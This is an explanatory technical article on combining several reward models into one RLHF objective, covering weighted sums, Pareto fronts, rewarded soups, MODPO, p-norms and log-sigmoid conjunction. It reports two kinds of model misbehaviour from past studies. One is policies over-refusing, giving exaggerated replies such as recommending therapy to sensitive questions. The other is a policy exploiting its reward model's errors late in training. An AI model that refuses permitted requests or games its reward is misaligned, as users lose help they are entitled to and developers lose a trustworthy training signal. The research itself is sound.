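# Combining several reward models into one training objective: sums, products and the requirement that every property hold

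## Why a response gets several scores, and how scores steer training

The later stages of training a language model usually include reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring program gives each response a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the scores are based on human judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the scoring program is typically also a language model, called the reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses a person would choose. The model being trained to write responses is called the policy.

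Developers want a response to be helpful, harmless and correct, and perhaps also short or in a particular format. Many score each of these properties separately, but the training algorithm can only maximize one number, so they have to choose a rule for combining the scores. They might add the scores, multiply them, use only the lowest, or give credit for one property only if another passes a threshold, though the choice hardly matters when the scores agree.

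A response's scores do not always agree. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a named person's private email address. The most helpful reply supplies the address, and the most cautious one refuses. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports a similar case from its experiments. The harmlessness-only reward model scored a refusal higher, in effect treating a request about email as a breach of privacy, while the helpfulness-only model scored the informative answer higher. A third model, trained on both kinds of judgement, also preferred the informative answer but gave it a lower score than the helpfulness-only model did.

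### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models mostly learn from pairs. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks one, because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links those choices to scores. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. Then

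P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A pair in which the chosen response leads by 2 has a loss of 0.13, while a pair in which it trails by 2 has a loss of 2.13, so badly misjudged pairs influence r the most.

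The formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt therefore changes nothing in the fit. More generally, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) predict identical choices for any function C of the prompt, so comparison data cannot distinguish them. A reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no evidence that the first prompt got the better response. By convention, developers often shift the scores so that they average zero on each prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues describe. Zero then means "average for this prompt", whether the typical response was excellent or dreadful.

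Each property's reward model has a free offset on every prompt. Adding the scores directly leaves the differences between responses unaffected by these offsets, because they shift every response's total by the same amount. But any non-linear transformation applied before adding is sensitive to the offset, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. This is why their log-sigmoid-centred transformation first subtracts a reference value.

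### What training does with the score

Call the single number that reaches the training algorithm the utility, u(x, y). It may be one raw reward or some combination of several. The obvious plan is to make expected utility as high as possible, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what goes wrong: the best policy under that objective puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the base policy, π₀, which is the model as it stood before this stage of training. For each prompt, the algorithm then seeks the policy π that maximises

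expected utility under π − γ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses that π produces. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient γ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Put both terms inside one average, so that the quantity to maximise is the average of u − γ log(π/π₀). Dividing by −γ turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − u/γ, which equals the average of log[π / (π₀ · exp(u/γ))]. The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and define

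π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/γ) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π⋆) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the KL term matters, and it is smallest, at zero, exactly when π = π⋆. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and adds that the optimum is unique because the objective is strictly concave.

Suppose the base policy refuses the email request 80% of the time and answers it 20% of the time. The refusal has utility 0, the answer has utility 2, and γ is 1. The refusal's weight stays at 0.8, and the answer's weight becomes 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing by the total, 2.28, gives a trained policy that answers 65% of the time. It would answer 40% of the time with γ at 2, and 93% with γ at 0.5. At γ = 1, this optimal policy scores 0.82 on the stated objective, compared with 0.40 for the base policy and 0.39 for a policy that always answers.

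The unidentified offset does not matter here. Adding 5 to both utilities multiplies both weights by the same factor (e⁵ when γ = 1), which cancels when we divide by Z(x). Training multiplies the base policy's odds between two responses by exp((u₁ − u₀)/γ), so a combination rule affects the ideal outcome only through the utility differences it creates between responses to the same prompt.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior and exp(u/γ) as the evidence. They conclude that a developer can fail in two separate ways, by specifying the wrong target distribution or by specifying the right one and approximating it badly. A faulty combination rule is a specification failure. A training algorithm such as GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same prompt, may cause an approximation failure by distorting a sound rule. *Unifying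 ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) still uses the formula, both for rewards from human preferences and for rewards from automatic correctness checks. The two cases differ only in where the reward comes from.

Actual training runs can stop far from this optimum. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set γ to 0.001. Their policies typically stayed within a KL divergence of 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected that they could have done without it. Taken literally, the formula implies that at this setting a reward lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. But they interpreted their training curves as showing that the policy stayed close to the initial one for most of the run. The formula is therefore better used to show the direction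 in which a utility shifts the policy than to predict where a run will end.

A developer can also use a score without any training, through best-of-k sampling, which draws k responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues call this rejection sampling and most often use k = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the KL divergence of the resulting output distribution from the base policy is at most log k − (k − 1)/k, or about 1.8 for k = 16.

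### Why developers separated the scores

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also published the most detailed early account of training for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Their models are now obsolete, but researchers still use their data. To produce it, crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. On the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful and honest response. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response.

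The first batch of data held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. A second batch, gathered with best-of-k sampling, added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. A third, from models already trained with RLHF, added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming comparisons. The two kinds of data were separate, but the team trained its main reward models on both together, and these models gave each response one score.

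The two kinds of data conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind performed far worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would get half the pairs right, so getting most of them wrong means that training on helpfulness had taught the model to prefer the more harmful response. Training on both kinds together helped, and it helped large models most. The team varied the share of helpfulness data from 0 to 100% in steps of ten and found that bigger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions. They also multiplied the harmlessness part of the loss by a weight. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

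The problem got worse when they trained policies on the pooled score. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" scores very well on a red-teaming prompt and is easy for a model to learn. Their data collection added to the problem. Workers always chose the more harmful response, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, notes that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but completely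 useless.

In a pooled reward model, the proportions of the training data determine how much helpfulness offsets a given amount of harm. Developers can't read this trade-off from the data, and can change it only indirectly, by adjusting the mix of prompts and training again. With a separate reward model for each property, developers can see both scores for every response, and can write down and change the rule that combines them. This is the main advantage of separate scores, and it holds even if the pooled model is accurate.

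It is less clear whether pooling also makes the reward model itself worse. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on the Anthropic data, some on helpfulness alone, some on harmlessness alone and some on both. Of the test items that at least one single-property model judged correctly, the mixed model also got an average of 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. In one set of adversarial instruction-following pairs, the harmlessness-only models were right 74% of the time, the helpfulness-only models 23% and the mixed models 21%. Even when a mixed model ranked the responses correctly, its scores were closer to zero. Bai and colleagues similarly observed that their mixed models were slightly under-confident. This matters for training because score differences drive changes in the policy.

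Tanwar and Atanasova found that nearly half of the neurons they had linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were linked to both, and that these shared neurons pushed the mixed model in opposite directions depending on which single-property model supplied their activations. One limit of the result is that their retention measure is strict. When the two single-property models disagree about a pair, one of them must be right, and the mixed model has to match that one. A more important limit is that they used small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and the Anthropic experiments found that mixing hurts small models most. It is still unknown how much of the interference remains in reward models of the sizes used today.

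Later work on combining helpfulness and harmlessness mostly measures them separately from the start. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate reward model to each half of the Anthropic data. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, whose annotators judged the two properties separately, and measures each property with its own model.

### Several properties are different from several opinions

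Developers also sometimes run several reward models to get more than one estimate of the same thing. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one model and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training model gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the training model's errors. In an ensemble like this, disagreement means that at least one model is wrong, and averaging the scores is a sensible way to reduce noise.

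When a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model disagree, both may be right, so methods for handling uncertainty about one property can mislead when applied to scores for different properties. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the reward of a single response as a random quantity. One of its results is an "optimistic" effective reward, β log E[exp(r/β)], where β has the same role as γ. This reward is never lower than the mean. For two equally likely estimates of 0 and 2, with β = 1, it is 1.43 rather than 1. Favouring the higher estimate can be defensible when both estimates concern one property. If the 0 were a harmlessness score and the 2 a helpfulness score, the same formula would give the response extra credit for having uneven scores.

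### Compensation, conjunction and the Pareto front

The table gives invented scores for four replies to the email request. For each property, zero is the reference value, and a response that scores above it counts as good.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Good on both? | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the private address | 3 | −1 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Declines, and suggests writing to the person's public office | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
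| Refuses flatly | −2 | 3 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Changes the subject | −2 | 1 | −1 | No | No |

The reply that supplies the address and the reply that suggests the public office have the same sum, because two extra points of helpfulness offset the loss of two points of harmlessness. This is compensation, in which a high score on one property makes up for a low score on another. By the ratio rule above, training on the sum would leave the odds between these two replies the same as under the base policy. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, object to averaging because it cannot distinguish a response with one extremely low score from a response that is mildly low on everything. Bai and colleagues had already written that there was "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, and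 guessed that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst outputs.

Conjunction, or logical AND, means that a response must be good on every property at once. Only the response that suggests the public office meets this requirement. Wang and colleagues make conjunction the goal of training on several properties, and they count a response as good on a property if it beats a reference response on that property.

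The Pareto front contains the outcomes in which no property can improve without another getting worse. Changing the subject is not on the front, because a flat refusal is equally unhelpful and more harmless. The other three replies are all on it, including the one that gives out a stranger's address, so choosing among them takes further judgement.

These verdicts require different amounts of information. To find the Pareto front, a developer needs only the order of the responses on each property. To rank them by sum, the developer also needs the size of the gaps, and must accept that a point of helpfulness is worth a point of harmlessness. To apply the conjunction, the developer needs a meaningful zero on each property. If every harmlessness score in the table were raised by 1.5, the order of the sums and the Pareto front would stay the same, but the reply that gives away the address would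 now pass on both properties. The shifted scores would fit the raters' comparisons just as well, so a developer who wants every property to hold must get the zero from another source.

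## The case for a weighted sum

A weighted sum works without that zero. The developer gives each property a fixed weight, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

u(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y) + … + wₙ · rₙ(x, y).

Like the plain sum, the weighted sum is unaffected by the offset in each property's scores. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, require the weights to be positive and to sum to 1. Only the ratios between weights affect how responses rank, but fixing their total helps in training because doubling every weight has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving γ, the coefficient of the KL penalty. Without a fixed total, a developer adjusting the weights could unintentionally change the relative strength of that penalty.

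The ratio of two weights sets how much of one property makes up for a loss in the other. In the email example, suppose helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w. The reply that supplies the private address then scores 4w − 1, the reply that suggests the public office scores 1, and the flat refusal scores 3 − 5w. With equal weights, the first two tie, as they did in the plain sum, because a point of harmlessness counts the same as a point of helpfulness. A developer who dislikes this result can lower w to 0.45, which makes a point of harmlessness worth about 1.22 points of helpfulness. The three replies then score 0.8, 1 and 0.75. Any w between 0.4 and 0.5 puts the public-office reply first.

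A colleague can read a weight, dispute it and change it. Much of the case for the weighted sum rests on this openness, which a pooled reward model lacks. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the current prices per kilo and the weighted sum is the money earned. The example also shows a weakness, because points of harmlessness have no market price and two reward models may use units of different sizes.

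A weighted sum gives partial credit for partial success. Suppose all of a policy's replies to some prompt fall below the reference value on helpfulness, some at −2 and some at −1, and are otherwise alike. A strict pass-or-fail rule fails them all, so it gives no basis for favouring one over another in training. A weighted sum scores the replies at −1 higher by w, the weight on helpfulness, so the policy can improve before it has produced any good replies. The drawback is that a response can also collect small credits while failing on the one property that mattered. But with positive weights, the sum never ranks a response below one that is worse on at least one property and better on none.

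### Why the sum suits any optimiser

The average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, so a developer can combine the scores into one number at the start and use it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Roijers and colleagues show how this can fail with other rules when rewards arrive in steps. They use the Tchebycheff function, which penalizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and adds a small penalty for the total shortfall. Suppose the ideal is (3, 3), and an agent earns (0, 3) in one step and (3, 0) in the next. Its total matches the ideal, so the penalty on the total is 0. Applied to each step separately, the function gives a penalty of 1.515 per step, or 3.03 altogether. Standard algorithms add up rewards step by step, so they would pursue the wrong goal. With equal weights, a weighted sum gives 3 whether it is applied to the total or to each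 step.

This advantage is smaller for language models than for robots or mines. A reward model usually scores a whole response once, at the end, so there are no steps to add up and a developer can pass any function of the scores to the algorithm. Even so, *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) found that nearly all earlier work on RLHF with several objectives had used a weighted sum. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) still uses weights to train image-captioning models on accuracy, coverage and language quality, although it rescales each score before adding. It also proves that if a developer adds the scores before GRPO computes its advantages, the algorithm cannot distinguish responses with equal totals.

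### Which outcomes the weights can reach

A policy can give response A to a prompt with probability q and response B the rest of the time. Its average score on each property is then q times A's score plus (1 − q) times B's. On a plot of helpfulness against harmlessness, the policy's pair of averages moves along the straight line from B to A as q rises from 0 to 1. Any two policies can be mixed in the same way, so the set of achievable averages is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

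No achievable pair of averages is better on both properties than a pair on the Pareto front, so the achievable set does not overlap with the quadrant above and to the right of that pair. Both regions are convex, so by a standard theorem a straight line can separate them. The line passes through the Pareto-optimal pair and has the form w₁ · helpfulness + w₂ · harmlessness = constant. Neither weight can be negative, because the quadrant extends without limit in both directions. No policy achieves a higher weighted sum under these weights, so every Pareto-optimal pair maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights.

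At the ends of the front, this result may hold only if one of the weights is zero. Where the front has a straight stretch, every point on it ties under the matching weights, so the weights alone do not determine where the policy ends up. The KL penalty breaks such ties, because the penalised objective has a single optimum. The argument still holds with the penalty, because a mix of two policies never has a larger KL divergence from the base policy than the average of their divergences. After the penalty, the mix therefore does at least as well on each property as the matching point on the straight line between the two policies.

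Roijers and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion for the case where a user's preferences over averages follow some unknown, possibly nonlinear, rule in which more of any property is always better. If the user accepts randomised policies, the developer needs only the policies that are best under some weighting, because mixtures of these can match or improve on any other policy. A user who insists on deterministic policies rules out such mixtures, so the developer needs the whole Pareto front.

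### What the averages hide

Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). Under weights w and 1 − w, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weights rank the third response first. The third response is on the Pareto front of the three, since neither of the others beats it on both properties. However, a policy that always gives the third response is not on the Pareto front of policies' average scores. A policy that chooses between the first two responses with equal probability averages (0.5, 0.5), which is higher on both properties, although it never gives a response that is good on both.

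Training on the sum makes the balanced response rarer. Suppose the reward models have equal weights, and the base policy gives it 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. By the formula for the optimal policy, the balanced response's share falls to 71% when γ is 0.1 and to under 3% when γ is 0.01.

If the third response had scored (0.55, 0.55), any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would have put it first. A weighted sum can put the balanced response first only if that response lies above the line between the two extremes. Suitable weights existed in the email example because the public-office reply lies above that line. It scores 1 on both properties, while the line from the reply that supplies the address to the flat refusal passes through a harmlessness of 0.6 where helpfulness is 1. But the same weights have to be used for every prompt, and a w that picks the balanced reply to one request may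 pick an extreme reply to another.

Roijers and colleagues describe a version of this problem in their mining example. Two sites each yield a different mineral, and a third yields some of both but less overall. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if no prices would make it the most profitable. They conclude that such an owner is using a non-linear rule, whether or not the owner knows it. However, alternating between the first two sites could give the clients more of both minerals than the third site would. This works because minerals can be stored and a client can wait a week to get both, whereas a person who asks a model a question gets only one reply.

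Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have names for the two ways of scoring a policy. Let f be the rule that combines the scores, and let **r** be the list of scores from one run of the policy.

- Scalarised expected returns (SER) score the average outcome: f(E[**r**]).
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR) average the scores of individual outcomes: E[f(**r**)].

The table applies both to the three responses, first with the minimum as f and then with an equally weighted sum.

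| Policy | Average scores | Minimum of the averages (SER) | Average of the minimums (ESR) | Weighted sum (SER and ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always (0.45, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the minimum, the coin toss wins under SER but loses badly under ESR, whereas with the weighted sum it wins under both. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) states the general result that the two criteria lead to the same policies when f is linear and to significantly different ones when it is not. A developer who cares about each reply therefore gains nothing by switching to ESR unless they also replace the weighted sum.

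*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) reports that most planning and learning research uses SER, and recommends ESR when the result of a single run is what matters. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that trades a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own result, not the average. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) reports the advice of Roijers and colleagues, which is to use SER if the policy will run many times and the returns accumulate across runs, and ESR otherwise.

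A deployed language model easily meets the first condition. It fails the second for harmlessness, because refusing one person's request does nothing for another person whose address the model gave out. The cost of generating long responses does add up over all requests, so scoring the average is reasonable for length. A weighted sum is therefore easier to defend for properties like length than for properties like harmlessness.

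### Choosing the weights after training

Even where averages are the right thing to score, someone has to choose the weights. Roijers and colleagues describe two situations in which nobody can do this in advance. In one, the weights depend on later information, as when a transport system must pay for its pollution in credits whose price changes daily. In the other, people cannot put a number on what they value, such as a view that a new railway would spoil. They argue that people find it easier to choose between real alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, so they suggest preparing a set of policies and then choosing among them. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* rejects weights for goals like helpfulness and harmlessness, arguing that they have "no natural scalarization", and instead sets minimum levels for the secondary goals.

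The direct way to prepare a set of policies is to run reinforcement learning once for each weighting. This takes a lot of compute, and the grid of weightings has to be fine because small changes in the weights can produce large changes in the policy. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a method that needs fewer training runs. They start several copies of one pretrained model, train each copy on a different reward, and take a weighted average of the copies' parameters. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of two trained copies, the combined model has the parameters (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂. Changing λ gives a new trade-off without further training, so two properties need only two training runs, however many trade-offs the developer wants to try.

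It is not obvious that averaging the models' parameters should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues hypothesize that an averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the same average of the separate models' scores, and that the averaged models together cover the Pareto front. They can prove approximate versions of these hypotheses only in a simplified setting with quadratic rewards, which is plausible when the models remain close to one another after fine-tuning. This is why a shared starting point matters, and the first hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

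They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, a small language model from 2023. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. They compared the resulting front with one from separate training runs on weighted sums, measuring the area between each front and an ideal point (lower is better). On news articles, the area was 0.367 for the soups and 0.340 for the separate runs. On Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. The soups, which take less compute, were therefore somewhat worse on news articles and about level on Reddit posts.

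These experiments provide little evidence about the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward models in the assistant task all rated whether an answer was adequate, so they gave several estimates of one property. One of the image experiments was a harder test, because training a model to locate small objects made it worse at locating large ones. Averaging the specialized models equally only restored the starting model's performance.

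Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, did measure helpfulness against harmlessness. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), trains one model per weighting but avoids reinforcement learning. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which uses the formula for the optimal policy in reverse. Solving that formula for the reward gives

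u(x, y) = γ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + γ · log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. DPO can then fit the policy to the raters' choices directly, as if the policy were the reward model.

For two properties, Zhou and colleagues set u to the weighted sum w_h r_h + w_s r_s, where h stands for helpfulness and s for harmlessness. Write ℓ(y) for log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). Rearranging for the helpfulness reward gives the predicted chance that a rater finds y₁ more helpful than y₂:

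σ( [γ(ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)) − w_s(r_s(y₁) − r_s(y₂))] / w_h ).

The developer first trains a harmlessness reward model, which supplies r_s, and then fits π to the helpfulness comparisons. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and y₁ scores 2 points higher than the other response on helpfulness, so 88% of raters choose it, but 2 points lower on harmlessness. The harmlessness term alone brings the number inside σ to 2, which predicts 88%. π therefore fits perfectly when it keeps the base policy's odds between the two responses. In theory, the method reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum.

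Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained with six weightings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In one experiment, two existing reward models replaced human raters so that the results could be checked exactly. The MODPO front was at least as good as the front from reinforcement learning, with generally better helpfulness and slightly worse harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning did well on harmlessness because a policy can score highly on it just by refusing. MODPO also consistently beat soups of DPO-trained models. When they trained on real human comparisons, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, the front had a similar shape. Each MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours to train, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. The evaluation had no human judges. Zhou and colleagues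 list their assumption that human preferences combine linearly as a limitation.

### Later results and the p-norm

A more recent shortcut, which Xiong and Singh take from earlier work by Shi and colleagues, requires neither averaging parameters nor a training run for each weighting. The developer trains one policy per property with the same γ, so that each is proportional to π₀ · exp(rᵢ/γ), then raises each policy's probabilities to the power wᵢ and multiplies them together. Because the weights sum to 1, the result is proportional to π₀ · exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/γ), which is the optimal policy for the weighted sum. The developer can therefore change the weights while the system is generating text. The identity is exact for whole responses but only approximate when the system applies it one token at a time.

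Xiong and Singh generalise the weighted sum to the p-norm, (α₁r₁^p + … + αₙrₙ^p)^(1/p), where the αᵢ are weights and p is at most 1. At p = 1 this is the weighted sum, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum, so values in between act as a kind of soft minimum. With equal weights and p = 0.5, a response that scores (1, 0) gets 0.25 and one that scores (0.45, 0.45) gets 0.45. The balanced response ranks first for any p below about 0.87. The formula needs scores that are not negative, and adding a constant to them can change the ranking, which does not happen with a weighted sum. Xiong and Singh's theory therefore fixes each reward's average under a known policy.

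Their algorithm reaches the non-linear goal through a series of weighted sums. The developer sets a target, such as a p-norm of at least 0.5. The algorithm starts with equal weights, builds a policy using the shortcut above, and estimates its average reward on each property. It then finds the nearest point that meets the target and uses the direction towards that point to adjust the weights for the next round. Xiong and Singh used seven rounds.

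They tested this on LLaMA2-7B after fine-tuning the model on the Anthropic data. The table gives the distance between each policy's average rewards and the target for helpfulness and harmlessness, with p = 0.5, so lower is better. The last row shows ordinary reinforcement learning on the p-norm itself, with negative rewards set to zero.

| Weight on helpfulness (the rest goes to harmlessness) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
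|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Singh's algorithm | 0.229 | 0.051 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.184 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.971 | 0.666 | 0.078 | 0.707 | 1.153 |
| Multiplied policies, fixed weights | 0.808 | 0.079 | 0.103 | 0.800 | 1.137 |
| Training on the p-norm | 0.555 | 1.459 | 1.314 | 1.004 | 1.526 |

The new algorithm came closest to the target at every weighting, but the comparison favours it, because it minimises the distance to the target and the two linear methods do not. For harmlessness and humour the gap was much smaller. Multiplying policies with fixed weights came within 0.003 of the new algorithm at equal weights and slightly beat it at 0.3 and 0.7. Training on the p-norm itself did worst at most weightings. Xiong and Singh attribute this to the clipping, since a reward held at zero gives the policy nothing to improve. In a separate test where the goal was to raise the lower of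 two average rewards, their algorithm beat an existing method on harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but lost to it on harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146).

The results fit the geometry, because the new algorithm's policies also come from weighted sums. The algorithm searched for its weights, while the linear methods were given theirs, so the linear methods' poor results are evidence against those particular weights more than against adding rewards. Like a weighted sum, the algorithm can also prefer a policy whose every response scores 0 on one property to a policy whose responses are all balanced. Xiong and Singh introduce the p-norm as a score for a single response, but their target applies it to a policy's average rewards. The coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) then scores 0.5 for every value of p, and the policy that always gives the balanced response scores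 0.45.

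## Adding log-probabilities so that every property must hold

Wang and colleagues want the policy to respond as if someone had filtered the base policy's output and kept only the responses that were good on every property. This goal applies to each response separately, so a policy cannot meet it through good averages alone. They use the goal to derive a utility that transforms each reward and then adds the results. *Reward Model Aggregation*, a 2023 workshop paper by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, had already proposed combining rewards through logical operations and had stressed the choice of reference values.

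### From "good" to a utility

Let G equal 1 if a rater judges a response good and 0 if not. Raters differ, so each response has some probability p(G = 1 | x, y) of passing. Suppose a developer draws responses from the base policy, shows each one to a rater and throws away those that fail. By Bayes' rule, the responses that survive have the distribution

p(y | x, G = 1) = π₀(y | x) · p(G = 1 | x, y) / p(G = 1 | x).

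The denominator is the same for every response to a prompt, so only the numerator affects their relative frequency. To let the developer make the filter stricter or looser, Wang and colleagues raise the pass probability to the power 1/γ:

target(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/γ).

At γ = 1, this is the filtered base policy. At γ = 0.5, it is the policy the developer would get if two independent raters had to approve each response, and at γ = 0.1, if ten had to.

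Training with a KL penalty has an optimum of its own, which is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/γ). The two distributions coincide if exp(u/γ) equals p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/γ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by γ gives

u(x, y) = log p(G = 1 | x, y).

A developer who accepts the filtering goal and the KL-penalised objective must therefore train on the logarithm of the pass probability. This utility is fixed except for an added constant for each prompt, which has no effect on training.

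The remaining step is to get that probability from a reward model. This is simple if raters labelled single responses as good or bad, because a reward model trained on such labels in the usual way learns the logit of p(G = 1 | x, y). The utility is then log σ(r). With pairwise comparisons, however, each prompt's rewards have an arbitrary offset, and only differences between rewards can be read as logits. Wang and colleagues solve both problems by defining a good response as one that a rater would prefer to a chosen reference response. If r_ref(x) is the reward of the reference response, the Bradley-Terry model gives the pass probability as σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), and so

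u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

This is the log-sigmoid-centred transformation, and the paper's first theorem derives it. Any offset appears in both r and r_ref, so the subtraction removes it.

The transformation matters even with one property, because it rewards further improvement less once a response is good. Suppose raters would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw rewards differ by 2.3, so at γ = 1 training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can distinguish two such responses. If they are right, the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

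This protection weakens as the KL penalty gets smaller. At γ = 0.02, close to the smallest values in the paper's runs, the factor of 1.01 grows to about 1.6.

### Requiring several properties at once

For several properties, let Gᵢ equal 1 if the response is good on property i and 0 otherwise. The goal is to sample from the base policy conditional on every Gᵢ equaling 1, so by the same argument the utility must be the log-probability that every property holds. Separate reward models do not determine this probability. If a response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, its chance of being good on both could be anywhere from 80% to 90%.

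Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each property is independent of the judgements on the others. The chance of passing on both is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives their second theorem:

u(x, y) = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref).

The independence assumption applies to judgements of a single response. Helpful responses can still be more harmful overall, as long as knowing one rater's verdict on a given response's helpfulness would not change the prediction of another rater's verdict on its harmlessness. If the assumption fails, the sum of the log-probabilities is no longer the log-probability that every property holds.

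### Multiplying odds and multiplying probabilities

Adding raw rewards also amounts to multiplying something. In the Bradley-Terry model, r − r_ref is the logit of the pass probability p, so exp(r − r_ref) is the odds of passing, p/(1 − p). At γ = 1, training on the sum of raw rewards multiplies the base policy's probability for a response by

[p₁/(1 − p₁)] × [p₂/(1 − p₂)],

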